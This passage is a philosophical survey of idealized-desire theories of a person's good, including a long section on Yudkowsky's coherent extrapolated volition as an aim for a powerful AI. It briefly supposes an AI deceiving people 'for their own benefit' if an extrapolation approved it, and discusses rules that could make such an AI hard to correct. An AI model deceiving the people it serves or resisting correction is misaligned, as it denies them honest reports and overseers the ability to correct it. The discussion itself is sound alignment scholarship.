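Smith expected different people's advisors to agree. Whether they agree is a separate issue from whether each gives a definite answer, since my good might be definite and still differ from yours. Smith meant that the advisors would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, not merely that they would accept the same facts about who has reason to do what. In Sobel's example, if we both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome, but our desires match in Smith's sense only if each of us wants the larger slice for himself, or each wants the other to have it.

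Smith thought that there could be no reasons for action without such agreement. Otherwise, he argued, two people disputing whether there is a reason to do something would be talking about different things, because each would mean a reason relative to himself. Sobel replied that they can still dispute what one particular person has reason to do. If reasons depend on what that person would want after deliberating properly, there is a fact to argue about, just as there is about how red wine affects the body.

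Smith also argued that if advisors' desires reflected whatever their actual selves happened to want, those desires would be arbitrary and have no authority. Sobel answers that his preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla gives him a reason to choose chocolate, even though he could be just as rational without it. He also finds it hard to believe that nobody would have a reason to avoid pain if rational advisors failed to agree. Sobel is surely right about a person's own good, since the appeal of desire theories lay in tying that good to what the person cares about.

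The beer and wine example allows for differences of taste, and Sobel credits Smith with a clear improvement there. But people do not treat all their preferences as tastes. Sobel borrows Allan Gibbard's contrast between spinach and cruelty. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Cruelty is a moral matter, but Gibbard also describes ideals about what kind of person to be, which people hold without thinking that reason requires them. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they lose all interest in fashion, while others treat fashion as a taste. For Smith's agreement to be complete, all rational advisors would have to sort preferences into tastes and ideals in the same way and share the same ideals. Personal ideals of this kind would have to disappear, and they are a large part of why people's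 ideas of a good life differ.

Smith argued that we can expect agreement because moral argument tends to produce it. The best explanation of this tendency, he said, is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. He pointed out that we already agree on a great deal, as our shared moral vocabulary shows, and that argument has helped to settle disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's.

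Sobel doubts that reason has produced moral agreement. Much of the argument that led people to agree was factually or logically faulty, or reached people who were badly placed to object, or succeeded because the speaker was persuasive. Much of it also rested on religious authority. People who share a moral vocabulary largely agree already, so their agreement is poor evidence that argument can bring together people who start far apart. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel does not think he has supplied any.

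Even such cases might not be enough, because Smith's claim covers every possible rational being. Hubin says that if all human beings did come to agree, the cause might be their shared humanity and not their rationality. He sees no reason why facts and coherence should lead someone who wants others' suffering for its own sake to want them to flourish. Deliberation might even push people apart. Someone who favours slightly steeper income taxes than his neighbour may become a radical egalitarian, while the neighbour comes to believe in laissez-faire.

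Hubin's other argument is that a single person could almost certainly make the same set of desires coherent in two equally good ways, as scientists can fit many theories to the same observations. For instance, the people in his example who cared only about their friends could also have removed the inconsistency by caring less about their friends, and the demand for unity does not determine which change they should make.

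Smith has since given up his argument, and now calls that attempt to vindicate morality a failure. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) describes two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each makes his views as coherent as he can, considers the other's premises, and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who thinks that morality rests on principles people could justify to one another. Smith cannot say which of them is the ideal reasoner without saying which started from credible premises, and he cannot say that without assuming what ideal reasoners would agree on. In 1994 he tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now thinks he failed to define these faults without the same assumption. He still believes that all reflective agents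 have the same moral obligations, but now argues for this from what it is to be an agent.

An account of a person's good does not need the agreement among fully rational people that Smith wanted. A theorist could keep his condition that an advisor's desires be general, coherent and unified while accepting that two fully rational people may want very different lives for themselves.

### What happens to a person's ends

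We can order all these positions by how much they allow a person's ends to change. The simplest desire theory keeps ends fixed, as does Railton's account on one reading. On the more plausible reading of Railton, learning may change the advisor's ends as a side effect.

Lewis is close to Railton, because full acquaintance may also change what people want or wish to want, and he adds nothing that would push their ends in any direction, though he does identify the ends a person would like to have. Brandt goes further by treating such changes as his test rather than as a side effect, and he uses repetition to strengthen them. But nobody going through cognitive psychotherapy is trying to acquire or lose a particular end, and any change is supposed to come from the facts alone.

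Smith's advisor deliberately changes ends for a formal purpose, to make the whole set more general and coherent, and in principle any end might meet that standard. Yudkowsky also has ends change deliberately, but in the direction the person wishes. He supposes that people have become more as they wish to be, a change that Lewis only consults them about.

In the case of the man who resents his brother, Brandt would ask whether the resentment fades when the man repeatedly goes over the facts of the quarrel. Smith would ask whether it fits with the man's other attitudes. If the man has forgiven several friends for doing the same thing and can find no relevant difference, Smith's advisor has reason to forgive the brother too, even if the resentment would have survived any amount of information. On Yudkowsky's conditions, the man's wish to stop resenting his brother counts directly in favour of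 an advisor who has stopped.

The order does not quite match the range from thin to thick, because a thin advisor can also change an end on purpose. Hubin imagines enjoying dangerous sports for their own sake and then discovering that this frightens the people he loves. The discovery does not reveal a mistake about means, but his stronger desire not to frighten his family gives him a reason to try to lose his taste for danger. Railton's conditions allow for this, since an advisor with full information would know about the family's fear and could see that changing the desire would serve the stronger one. Whether the advisor would want the change depends on how much he cares about his family, whereas Smith requires every advisor to care about coherence.

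## Extrapolated volition: the fuller set of conditions

Brandt, Lewis and Smith wanted to explain what makes things good, or what gives people reasons to act. Yudkowsky had a practical problem, because he expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more powerful than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he tried to state what it should aim at, leaving aside the harder question of how to build it so that it kept to that aim.

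Yudkowsky thought the obvious goals for an AI would turn out badly. Programmers might tell the AI to make people smile, and it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If they gave it a few moral principles instead, the list would omit most of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, and the AI might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. The principles might also be wrong. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks whether we too will look like barbarians to people a few years from now. He therefore wanted the AI to work out what people would want if they had improved in certain ways, and to act on that.

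Yudkowsky defined this goal for humankind as a whole, and some of his conditions concern how to combine the wishes of different people. The others make sense for one person. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on his idea, last edited in April 2026, people often use the term outside discussions of AI for what an idealized version of a single person would want. Yudkowsky imagines the AI making a detailed model of each mind and predicting how a series of upgrades would change it. The AI would add new knowledge, have the person think for a year, and see what she believed after growing up for another fifty years.

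### Knowing more and thinking faster

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says there is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and calls this Fred's "volition", as distinct from his decision to ask for box A.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and would later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed it was there. If he had known where it was, he would have chosen B. These reasons all favour box B in Fred's case, but in other cases some can apply without the others. Sidgwick's contented pig, for instance, has no regrets. The appeal to what Fred wanted covers only mistakes about means. The last reason is the most flexible, because a theorist can replace "if he had known" with other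 suppositions about Fred, as Yudkowsky does in his remaining conditions.

One of these conditions is that people "thought faster." Suppose you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, you would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and you would prefer it. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons.

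In the diamond and banana examples, the end is fixed and the improvement only finds a better means. More thought can also change ends. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later article from an explanatory website that Yudkowsky contributed to, describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The article does not count every change of mind as an improvement, since a pattern of rotating spirals might alter someone's opinions by disrupting the brain. Brandt had also excluded some influences, but he chose them himself, whereas the article uses the conditions people would endorse for telling a valid argument from one that merely changes their minds.

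### Becoming the person one wishes to be

Yudkowsky's next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". He first imagines that Fred consciously believes murder is wrong but has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man called Steve. Yudkowsky would refuse on ethical grounds to kill Steve for Fred, but he sets this aside to ask only whether doing so would help Fred, and concludes that it would not.

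In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he must because Steve hurts other people. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind and find that he hates Steve and that his claim to be protecting others is a rationalization. We also find that he believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, an idea he got from the people he grew up among. When we project his psychological growth, this hope deepens, even after he learns that there are no such beings. Finally, we predict that if his hatred weakened, he would reject his decision and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

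This conclusion depends on what Fred hopes to become. If he had admired his hatred and wished for more of it, the same condition would have led to the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of dependence. Asked why an AI should not simply follow the wisest people, he replied that it can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgments of wisdom. You can ask what you would think wisdom is if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the slightly wiser person who results, and so on. You cannot start by asking what you would think if you were wiser, because the extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self".

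### Growing up with other people

The extrapolated Fred also develops among other people. Yudkowsky did not want to predict the person someone would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell", so he added the condition that we "had grown up farther together". He thought this would be more accurate, since people spend their lives among others, and that social influence helps to make people nice, though not all of it does. He allowed that our volition might exclude some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

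For Railton, other people matter as part of Fred's circumstances. Fred's advisor would know everything about his neighbours and might want him to spend more time with one of them. On Yudkowsky's condition, the extrapolated Fred has also lived with these neighbours for decades while they too grew up, and this has helped to form his wishes. What Fred would want therefore depends partly on other people's characters, which is one source of the objections to this condition.

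### Which desires to count

Another condition is that the AI should extrapolate our volition "as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky means that a person's volition should reflect only the desires and parts of their personality that they would want it to reflect. The AI would have to settle whether Fred wants his hatred included before working out what his volition favours. This gives a second way to reach the verdict on Steve, because Fred might want the AI to leave out his hatred even if it would not weaken.

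Fred may want his hatred excluded when he is calm, but want it counted and his principles ignored when he is in a rage, and it is not obvious which Fred should decide this. Yudkowsky requires the procedure to be consistent under reflection, which means, roughly, that the person it extrapolates would approve of it, but more than one procedure might meet this condition. He accepts a similar possibility for humankind, that different starting definitions of volition could each lead to a final definition that is best by its own standard. The Arbital article also mentions the difficulty of deciding which parts of the self should control the others when self-control increases.

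### Distance, spread and muddle

The more conditions an AI applies, the further it moves from anything Fred has said. Yudkowsky therefore proposed measures of how much to trust an extrapolation, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Yudkowsky calls the starting point, the person's actual decision, ground zero. A volition is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, as Fred would on hearing that the diamond is in box B. It is at medium distance if it would become "massively obvious in retrospect" only after long education and argument, which is where Yudkowsky puts the verdict on Steve. At long distance, the person cannot understand the volition at all. A volition that merely outrages or annoys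 Fred is not at long distance, since he has to understand it to be outraged.

Distance depends partly on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if changing one's own mind were routine, we would think of Fred's regret after losing his hatred much as we think of his regret on finding the box empty, and we would call the distance short.

Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education before he could say how to design an AI, and today's Fred might not recognize the person who finally answered. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant to the design. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to create a machine that covered the solar system with them.

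Spread measures how unpredictable a volition is. You may predictably want a banana tomorrow, or you may have a 30 percent chance of wanting one, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Becoming a better person can reduce spread. Someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. Becoming a better person can also increase spread, since a person who cannot decide what kind of person to be leaves hundreds or millions of later decisions open.

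Muddle is the degree to which a person's volition contradicts itself. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but complain indignantly if you didn't get one. Fred's volition about the boxes would be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he were wrong, and was still indignant when he found box A empty.

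Others can act on a person's wishes even when those wishes are inconsistent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could let this person choose from all three at once, find out which they would enjoy most, or predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If what they would ask for depended heavily on how someone explained the circularity, we could fall back on the other two methods. We could also leave the toppings to them and make sure that the pizza was not poisoned, because their preference on that point is clear. In a remark quoted in the entry, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means an AI extrapolating a human being should act only on the coherent parts of the result, and should keep options open where the extrapolation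 could settle in several places. It does not mean that anyone's extrapolated volition will be coherent as a whole.

If spread and muddle become too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to put the problem aside and call a programmer, or to shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

### Vetoes and commands

Yudkowsky thought that as our future selves become more distant from us, their commands should weaken much faster than their vetoes. In his example, there is an 80 percent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would set a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason that we could understand. He does not think this would be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably would be a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

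He explains the difference by noting that preventing one particular thing leaves nearly every other future open, whereas bringing about one particular thing rules out nearly all the others. The narrower the range of futures that a volition is meant to avoid, the less agreement he requires before the AI acts on it, and the more distant the selves who may issue the warning. Steering people towards a narrow range of futures needs more agreement and more predictability. A long chain of extrapolation is also likely to contain an error, and obeying a mistaken veto usually does less harm than obeying a mistaken command. For example, if the cheesecake prediction is wrong, the only result of following the veto is that people kept some cakes.

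However, a veto can be as disruptive as most commands. Yudkowsky suggests that future people might regard sending children to school as a crime. If our distant selves vetoed schools, almost every family would have to live differently. His explanation allows for this, since forbidding all schools rules out a very wide range of futures and so would need wide agreement. The rule is better understood as a preference for leaving options open than as a preference for prohibitions as such.

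A person's more distant wishes sometimes override their present ones, but not always. Fred's momentary whim counts for something in his volition, but if he would later shriek in horror at it, the later reaction may win despite being more distant. Yudkowsky did not regard the exact rules as settled. Before finishing the essay, he had decided that they described a pleasant world to live in but might not belong in the AI's initial procedure, because they could make it too hard to correct.

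### Where a friend should stop

A friend of Fred's who knows that the diamond is in box B could tell him so, open both boxes, give him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The friend could also let Fred make the mistake so that Fred chooses more carefully next time. Fred's volition does not determine which of these would be best, but all of them are close to something Fred would accept.

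Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life a friend should not extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree. People are bad at predicting what others would want, and evolution has left them too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protests. Society recognizes some dangerous exceptions, such as parents deciding for their children.

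The limit does not apply in the same way to a powerful AI. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that warns him when a wish is dangerous. Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. Fred could survive most of the mistakes his friends let him make, because their power is limited, but a genie can make any mistake fatal. It would also lack the evolved urge to interfere, which removes one reason for restraint. The other reason would still apply if it predicted people badly.

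Yudkowsky did not want the AI to argue people into agreement, because he feared they would stop working out their own philosophies and look to their volitions for answers. He also denied that anyone has a duty to change their opinions to match an extrapolation. Railton, by contrast, expected a person to feel some pull once convinced that her advisor wanted something for her. We can test Railton's advisor against that reaction. An AI acting at medium distance acts without that test, relying on its own estimate that Fred would agree after enough education.

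### Railton's advisor on the diamond and on Steve

Railton's advisor knows everything about Fred's circumstances, including which box the diamond is in, and would want Fred to choose box B. Yudkowsky extrapolates Fred's volition and reaches the same result by imagining a Fred who knows where the diamond is and chooses box B for himself. This is the example model, which fails for the man who needs to look up the time of a film but happens to give the right answer here. Yudkowsky switches to the advice model, without remarking on it, when he describes distant selves warning us not to do something we will regret.

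Railton's and Yudkowsky's conditions may give different results in the case of Fred and Steve. Railton's advisor would know that Fred acts from hatred, that the talk of protecting others is an excuse, what killing a man would do to the rest of Fred's life, and that Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody. In many versions of the story, this would be enough for the advisor to want Fred to leave Steve alone. But Railton's conditions do not reduce the advisor's hatred. Nor does the advisor necessarily foresee the remorse on which Yudkowsky relies, because Fred feels it only if his hatred weakens. If Fred's hatred would last all his life and outweigh his other desires, the advisor might want him to kill Steve. Railton would then have to count the killing among the repulsive things that can be non-morally good for someone.

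Extrapolated volition excludes the killing even then, provided that Fred really does wish to be free of hatred. Railton's advisor treats this wish as one desire among many and decides how much weight to give it, whereas Yudkowsky uses it to change the person whose opinion he will ask. A weak but sincere wish to be less hateful could therefore have little effect on what Railton's advisor recommends and still reverse the result of extrapolated volition.

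Which verdict seems right depends on how we understand Fred's hatred. If it is a part of him like any other, then removing it, as Yudkowsky does, means consulting someone other than Fred. If it is more like a false belief, which Fred would correct if he could, then Railton leaves a mistake uncorrected. Fred's hope favours the second view, because he regards the hatred as a fault. But people also wish away parts of themselves out of shame or convention, and Fred acquired his hope from a myth. Yudkowsky guards against this by checking that Fred would keep the hope if he stopped believing the myth.

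### Idealized and extrapolated agents

Railton describes what his advisor is like but not how an ordinary person would become that way. Yudkowsky specifies a series of changes and asks who would result. In their essay, crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser mark this difference by distinguishing idealized agents from extrapolated ones. An idealized agent is a version of a person with certain ideal characteristics, such as knowing every logical truth or thinking infinitely fast. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after undergoing certain changes or experiences. It must come from the original person by a definite process, but it need not be ideal in any respect, though a useful one often will be. Some philosophers' advisor theories also use extrapolation.

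The difference helps explain why Yudkowsky needed his measures. An extrapolated Fred has learned things in some order and talked with particular people, and a different history might have given him different wishes. We can ask how many steps separate him from the actual Fred and how firm each step is. An agent defined only by his perfections has no such steps to examine, so it is harder to say what would make one description of his wishes more trustworthy than another.

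In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky doubted that either term describes what he had in mind. Extrapolation, as defined there, sounded to him like performing surgery on a mind and then predicting what it would do. He meant something more general, in which the AI builds an accurate model of how a person decides and alters it in well-defined ways. An accurate model of a person would be very messy, and he thought that turning it into consistent advice might take more than adding knowledge or running it forward in time.

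Because of this practical aim, the authors treat Yudkowsky's proposal as a method for finding out what is good for someone, not as a theory of it. He compares the problem to writing a chess program. A philosophy student advises the programmer that the program should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones that nobody will later regret. This is true but useless, because the programmer needs a definition that a computer could in principle apply. For example, a good move might be one that leads, given the opponent's replies, to a position that a definite rule counts as won. No computer can check every line of play, but a program can approximate this definition. A computer could also approximate the result of adding true beliefs to a model of Fred and letting it run for longer. Since an approximation is enough, the authors think that a vote among several simulated versions of a person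 might serve an AI well enough, even if it would fail as a definition of that person's good.

Yudkowsky also ties the method to what is right. In 2004 he wrote that he could only take the reply he would give after all these changes, "and call it the right answer". The first of the Arbital articles develops this into a theory of what people mean by "right". It compares rightness to the number of apples on a table, which someone may miscount and which would not change if a pill changed his belief about it. In the same way, a pill that made someone want to kill would not make killing right, because by "right" this person means whatever would result from extrapolating the mind they have now. The article names Railton's theory among its closest antecedents, and the pill example plays much the same role as Railton's independence requirement, though the article is about what Fred means by "right"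 rather than what is good for him.

### Later descriptions of the conditions

The Arbital articles also reword the conditions. They list three directions in which to extrapolate one person: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having greater "reflectivity", which means knowing oneself better and, to some degree, having more self-control. Reflectivity replaces becoming the person one wishes to be, and growing up with others is no longer on the list.

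The new wording comes closer to Railton. One of its examples is a man who believes that he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of all his emotions, he would find a great deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. This resembles Fred's case, but self-knowledge is enough to change the man's mind. Railton's advisor has complete knowledge of himself, so he would see the bitterness too. The article on AI still differs from Railton in supposing that people also have better self-control or can modify themselves, so the man could get rid of his bitterness. According to the LessWrong copy of the article, last updated by Yudkowsky and other editors in August 2023, the idea is too difficult for anyone's first very powerful AI, which should perform some limited task instead.

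Recent defenders describe the process more loosely. habryka, in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), asks what Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, was under no pressure to keep his hold on Russia, could make himself smarter and wiser, and could learn any fact or get the result of any experiment. The 2004 list doesn't include the absence of pressure, which matters to habryka's argument that rulers do many of their worst acts to stay in power. Growth is also optional, so someone content with himself might choose to change very little. habryka guesses that most people, including most bad ones, would end up wanting a world full of happy and flourishing beings, but allows that people may come to differ radically as they reflect. Some readers thought that a taste for cruelty could survive the process. A commenter on a reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite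 bad* (2026), guessed that around one percent of people have more sadism than empathy even when they are under no pressure.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), an academic paper on AI that helps people to flourish, gives a different list of conditions. It describes extrapolated volition as what humanity would want if it were more intelligent, wise, knowledgeable and reflective, and less confused, and had more time to deliberate. Anyone applying the wisdom condition would need a standard of wisdom, which Yudkowsky had tried to get from the person whose volition is extrapolated. The paper does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

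*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also favours an idealized target over people's current preferences, but objects that extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down". If the extrapolation approved of deceiving people for their own benefit, an AI that followed it would deceive them. The paper argues that the AI should stay honest whatever the extrapolation favours. Yudkowsky had earlier considered building in fixed limits of this kind and decided against it. He expected humankind's volition to add a bill of rights, but thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

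## What justifies idealizing, and how much it justifies

Yudkowsky did not trust himself to write a bill of rights for the AI, but he did list the changes the AI would imagine in people before consulting them. Both his list and Railton's shorter one could contain mistakes. If a person's good is whatever her advisor wants for her, a theorist has to explain why an advisor improved in these particular ways should have that authority. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that most theories of this kind cannot explain this.

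### The watch that is always right

Enoch argued that if the advisor's wishes make things good for someone, information and careful thought would not make her more accurate, because she has nothing to detect. They would improve her if her job were to detect what is good for that person. Similarly, charging a watch's battery and cleaning its mechanism can make it more reliable because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would be as accurate as any other, and charging it would not improve its accuracy.

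Another reason theorists might give for idealizing is that informed desires fit our judgments about particular cases much better than actual desires do. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that we could construct any number of theories that fit those judgments, so a theory needs something else in its favour. This complaint is more pressing because, as Heathwood notes, theorists who already accept idealization are tempted to use it whenever a problem arises, for instance by hoping that nobody with full information would want to torture kittens. It is hard to see why information must always extinguish such a desire, and some critics suspect that these theorists have unconsciously made the removal of bad desires part of the process of idealizing.

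Lewis had pointed to the way people already justify their choices. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch thought this practice supported the other side, because most people believe, perhaps falsely, that some things are valuable whatever anyone wants, and they use their imagination to see those things better. They treat their desires as a guide to that value, as we treat an ordinary watch as a guide to the time.

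Enoch allowed one exception, for theorists who say openly that ordinary thought about value is confused and offer a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. Such theorists do not need to show that people have been treating informed desires as the source of value all along. Sobel points out that this exception covers a great deal, since Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their accounts in this spirit.

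A revisionary theorist still has to say what the new concept is for, and the purpose affects which conditions he can defend. Railton wanted a person's good to be discoverable by ordinary inquiry and to help explain what happens to people, so he had a reason to keep to facts about bodies, minds and circumstances. Someone who wants a safe goal for a very powerful AI might reasonably choose other conditions. The exception permits a wide range of idealized advisors, including very thick ones, but gives no reason to prefer one until we agree on the purpose.

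Railton also has a more direct answer to Enoch. On his account, the advisor's wish only indicates that a thing is good, so he can improve the advisor to make the wish a more reliable sign, just as we charge a watch so that it shows the right time. But he identifies the facts that make the thing good as those the advisor would draw on. Enoch could still ask why those facts matter, rather than the ones that would move a kinder or less informed advisor.

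### Tasting ice cream

Sobel thinks that Enoch missed the best reason for idealizing. He also doubts that theorists chose full information to reach answers they already wanted. A common complaint about full-information theories is that nobody can know much about what a fully informed advisor would want, so appealing to her would be a poor way to secure a particular answer.

Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. They can tell a good test from a bad one without knowing or caring which flavour will win, because a good test gives her an accurate idea of what each flavour is like.

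In the same way, an advisor's information gives her an accurate idea of what it would be like to live different lives. There are facts about what each life would be like, including how it would feel from the inside, and these are not facts about what is good. Sobel can therefore accept Enoch's point that improvement needs something to aim at. The advisor improves by coming closer to the truth about the options, and her desires then determine which is good for the person.

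Sobel argues that a desire theorist should care about accuracy because people benefit from getting what they want. The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart wants the marriage as she imagines it, so the real one would not give her what she wanted. A desire that remains when a person pictures its object accurately is more truly a desire for that object. Sobel concludes that a theory based on getting what one wants has good reason to prefer such desires, even without an independent standard of the good.

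This argument is persuasive where information would remove a desire, but less so where it would create one. The man who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, so he has no desire that rests on a false description. To count pineapple as good for him, Sobel must also claim that a thing can suit a person who does not yet want it. Enoch denies that a desire theorist can claim this. He thinks Railton's demand that people's good should engage them concerns people as they actually are, so the theory should start from their actual desires.

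Sobel replies that he would like butter pecan ice cream if he tried it, and that this is enough to show that it suits him. People who arrive in a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse to ask because the answer might give them alien desires. Sobel adds that Enoch's starting point would give authority to every actual desire, including those a person disowns, which really are alien to her. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch still complains that these theorists let only some of our responses count. But Sobel seems to have the better argument about alienation, at least for desires that a person would readily form after a taste or a few facts.

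Sobel mentions another justification for idealizing, in the spirit of David Hume. Desires cannot be true or false, but reason can discover facts, so desires formed with complete and accurate information are those that reason has influenced as far as it can. Sobel sets this justification aside because it does not match what the theorists required. Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination.

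The accuracy argument does not require complete information either. The ice cream taster has to know the flavours but not the history of the dairy. An advisor choosing between lives for someone has to know a great deal to understand those lives, but the argument gives her no reason to learn every fact about snails. This matters in imagined cases where learning such facts would make someone want to count blades of grass. On Sobel's argument, a theorist can leave the snails out, since learning about them does not improve anyone's picture of a life of counting grass. But if an accurate picture of that life were enough to make someone want it, Sobel would have to accept that the life was good for that person.

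### Doing without an advisor

Some philosophers think that a desire theory works better without any idealization. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires. In his view, others have moved to informed desires because people's desires can rest on false beliefs, and because people can lack a desire when they lack a true belief. He thinks that neither reason justifies the move. The title of Lin (2019), *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize*, states the same conclusion.

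The simple theory needs no advisor in the case of the bleach. On Murphy's view, as Heathwood reports it, there are no instrumental desires, so the thirsty woman has no desire for the contents of the glass that a theory would have to discount. Murphy's view also helps Hubin, who counts only the ends people actually have, to answer an objection from Enoch. Enoch asked why some desires should count and others not, and thought this challenge exactly like the one he put to idealizers. If people desire only their ends, Hubin has not left any desires out.

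Counting only what a person wants as an end seems to leave out some things that are good for them. Heathwood describes a father who wants to see straight A's on his son's report card, and does. This seems good for the father, though he may want the grades only as a means. A defender could say that the father wants his son to do well and that the grades show this, but then what is good for the father is his son's success, not the report card.

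The restriction also leaves some ill-informed desires in place. In another of Heathwood's examples, a man craves a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood gives his usual answer, that eating the pie would be good for the man in itself but bad on balance. An informed-desire theorist has to assume that the man would stop wanting the pie if he knew about the allergy. Heathwood does not need this assumption, which is an advantage, since people often go on craving what they know will hurt them.

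The simple theory can give a similar answer about desires that people lack. The man who has never tasted pineapple will want more of it as soon as he takes a bite, and satisfying that new desire will be good for him. When someone instead gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes her disappointment as a sign that she never had an end that the thing would satisfy.

Comparing whole lives is harder. Heathwood notes that a desire theorist can judge a life by adding up the desires satisfied and frustrated in it, or can say that the best life is the one the person most wants to lead. These methods can conflict, because someone may prefer a life in which fewer of her desires are satisfied. Adding up desires requires only predicting what the person would want in each life and whether she would get it, but relying on her preference between lives requires an advisor, since nobody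 has a serious preference between lives she knows almost nothing about.

Murphy does not himself accept the theory of well-being he defends here. In a later book, *Natural Law and Practical Rationality*, he argues that well-being is objective, and he distinguishes the simple version from the informed one while attacking theories that make well-being depend on desire. Like Enoch, he opposes such theories but thinks they should appeal to actual desires. A desire theorist might suspect that opponents recommend this version because it is easier to refute, but Heathwood does not defend it for that reason.

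### Eight ways to be wrong

The simple theory works best for people who already have definite ends. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes Clippy, a robot whose only goal is to make paperclips, and whose programmers have written this goal in a slot in its design. To find out what is valuable relative to Clippy, we could read what is in the slot. Making Clippy cleverer and better informed, and checking that the goal stayed the same, would tell us nothing new about what it valued.

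Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no slot that holds a definite set of values. On his view, our beliefs, values and habits of thought are a tangled mess, which idealizers hope to turn into such a set. This is a much stronger reason to bring in an advisor than the glass of bleach, and she has to do much more.

Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whom idealizers would like to correct. The examples concern what is valuable relative to a person, which is broader than what is good for that person, but the kinds of correction are the same.

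| Person | Present attitude | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his new puppy to be happy | Learning that the puppy is an unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Learning that her passion comes from wanting to impress a friend and fit in with her peers |
| Cindy | Tries to raise average well-being, because she accepts average utilitarianism | Learning more about the theory's counterintuitive implications |
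| Denny | Is inclined to buy a $10,000 grand piano, though he knows the money could save several lives | Imagining those lives vividly, or seeing the difference the money made |
| Ernesto | Does not want to cut off his hand, which he must do to escape from under a boulder and live | Stepping back and reflecting calmly |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to trade holidays accordingly | Reflecting on the money she can lose this way |
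| Giovanni | Thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, permissible to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the cases do not differ morally | Having to give up one of the three, in which case he would drop the last |
| Harriet | Sadistically wants a co-worker to fail and suffer | Nothing new, but she already wishes that she did not want this |

Carlsmith counts only Alfred as plainly making a mistake about means. Alfred takes the puppy to the park to make it happy, but nothing he does there could do that. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing attracts people partly because they confuse it with correcting mistakes like Alfred's. Ernesto might also count, since he presumably wants to live and can do so only by cutting off his hand, but he already knows this. Francene might count too, since she loses money she would rather keep. Still, the other corrections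 require the advisor to reject some of a person's ends or decide between them, and a theorist needs a separate argument for each way of doing so.

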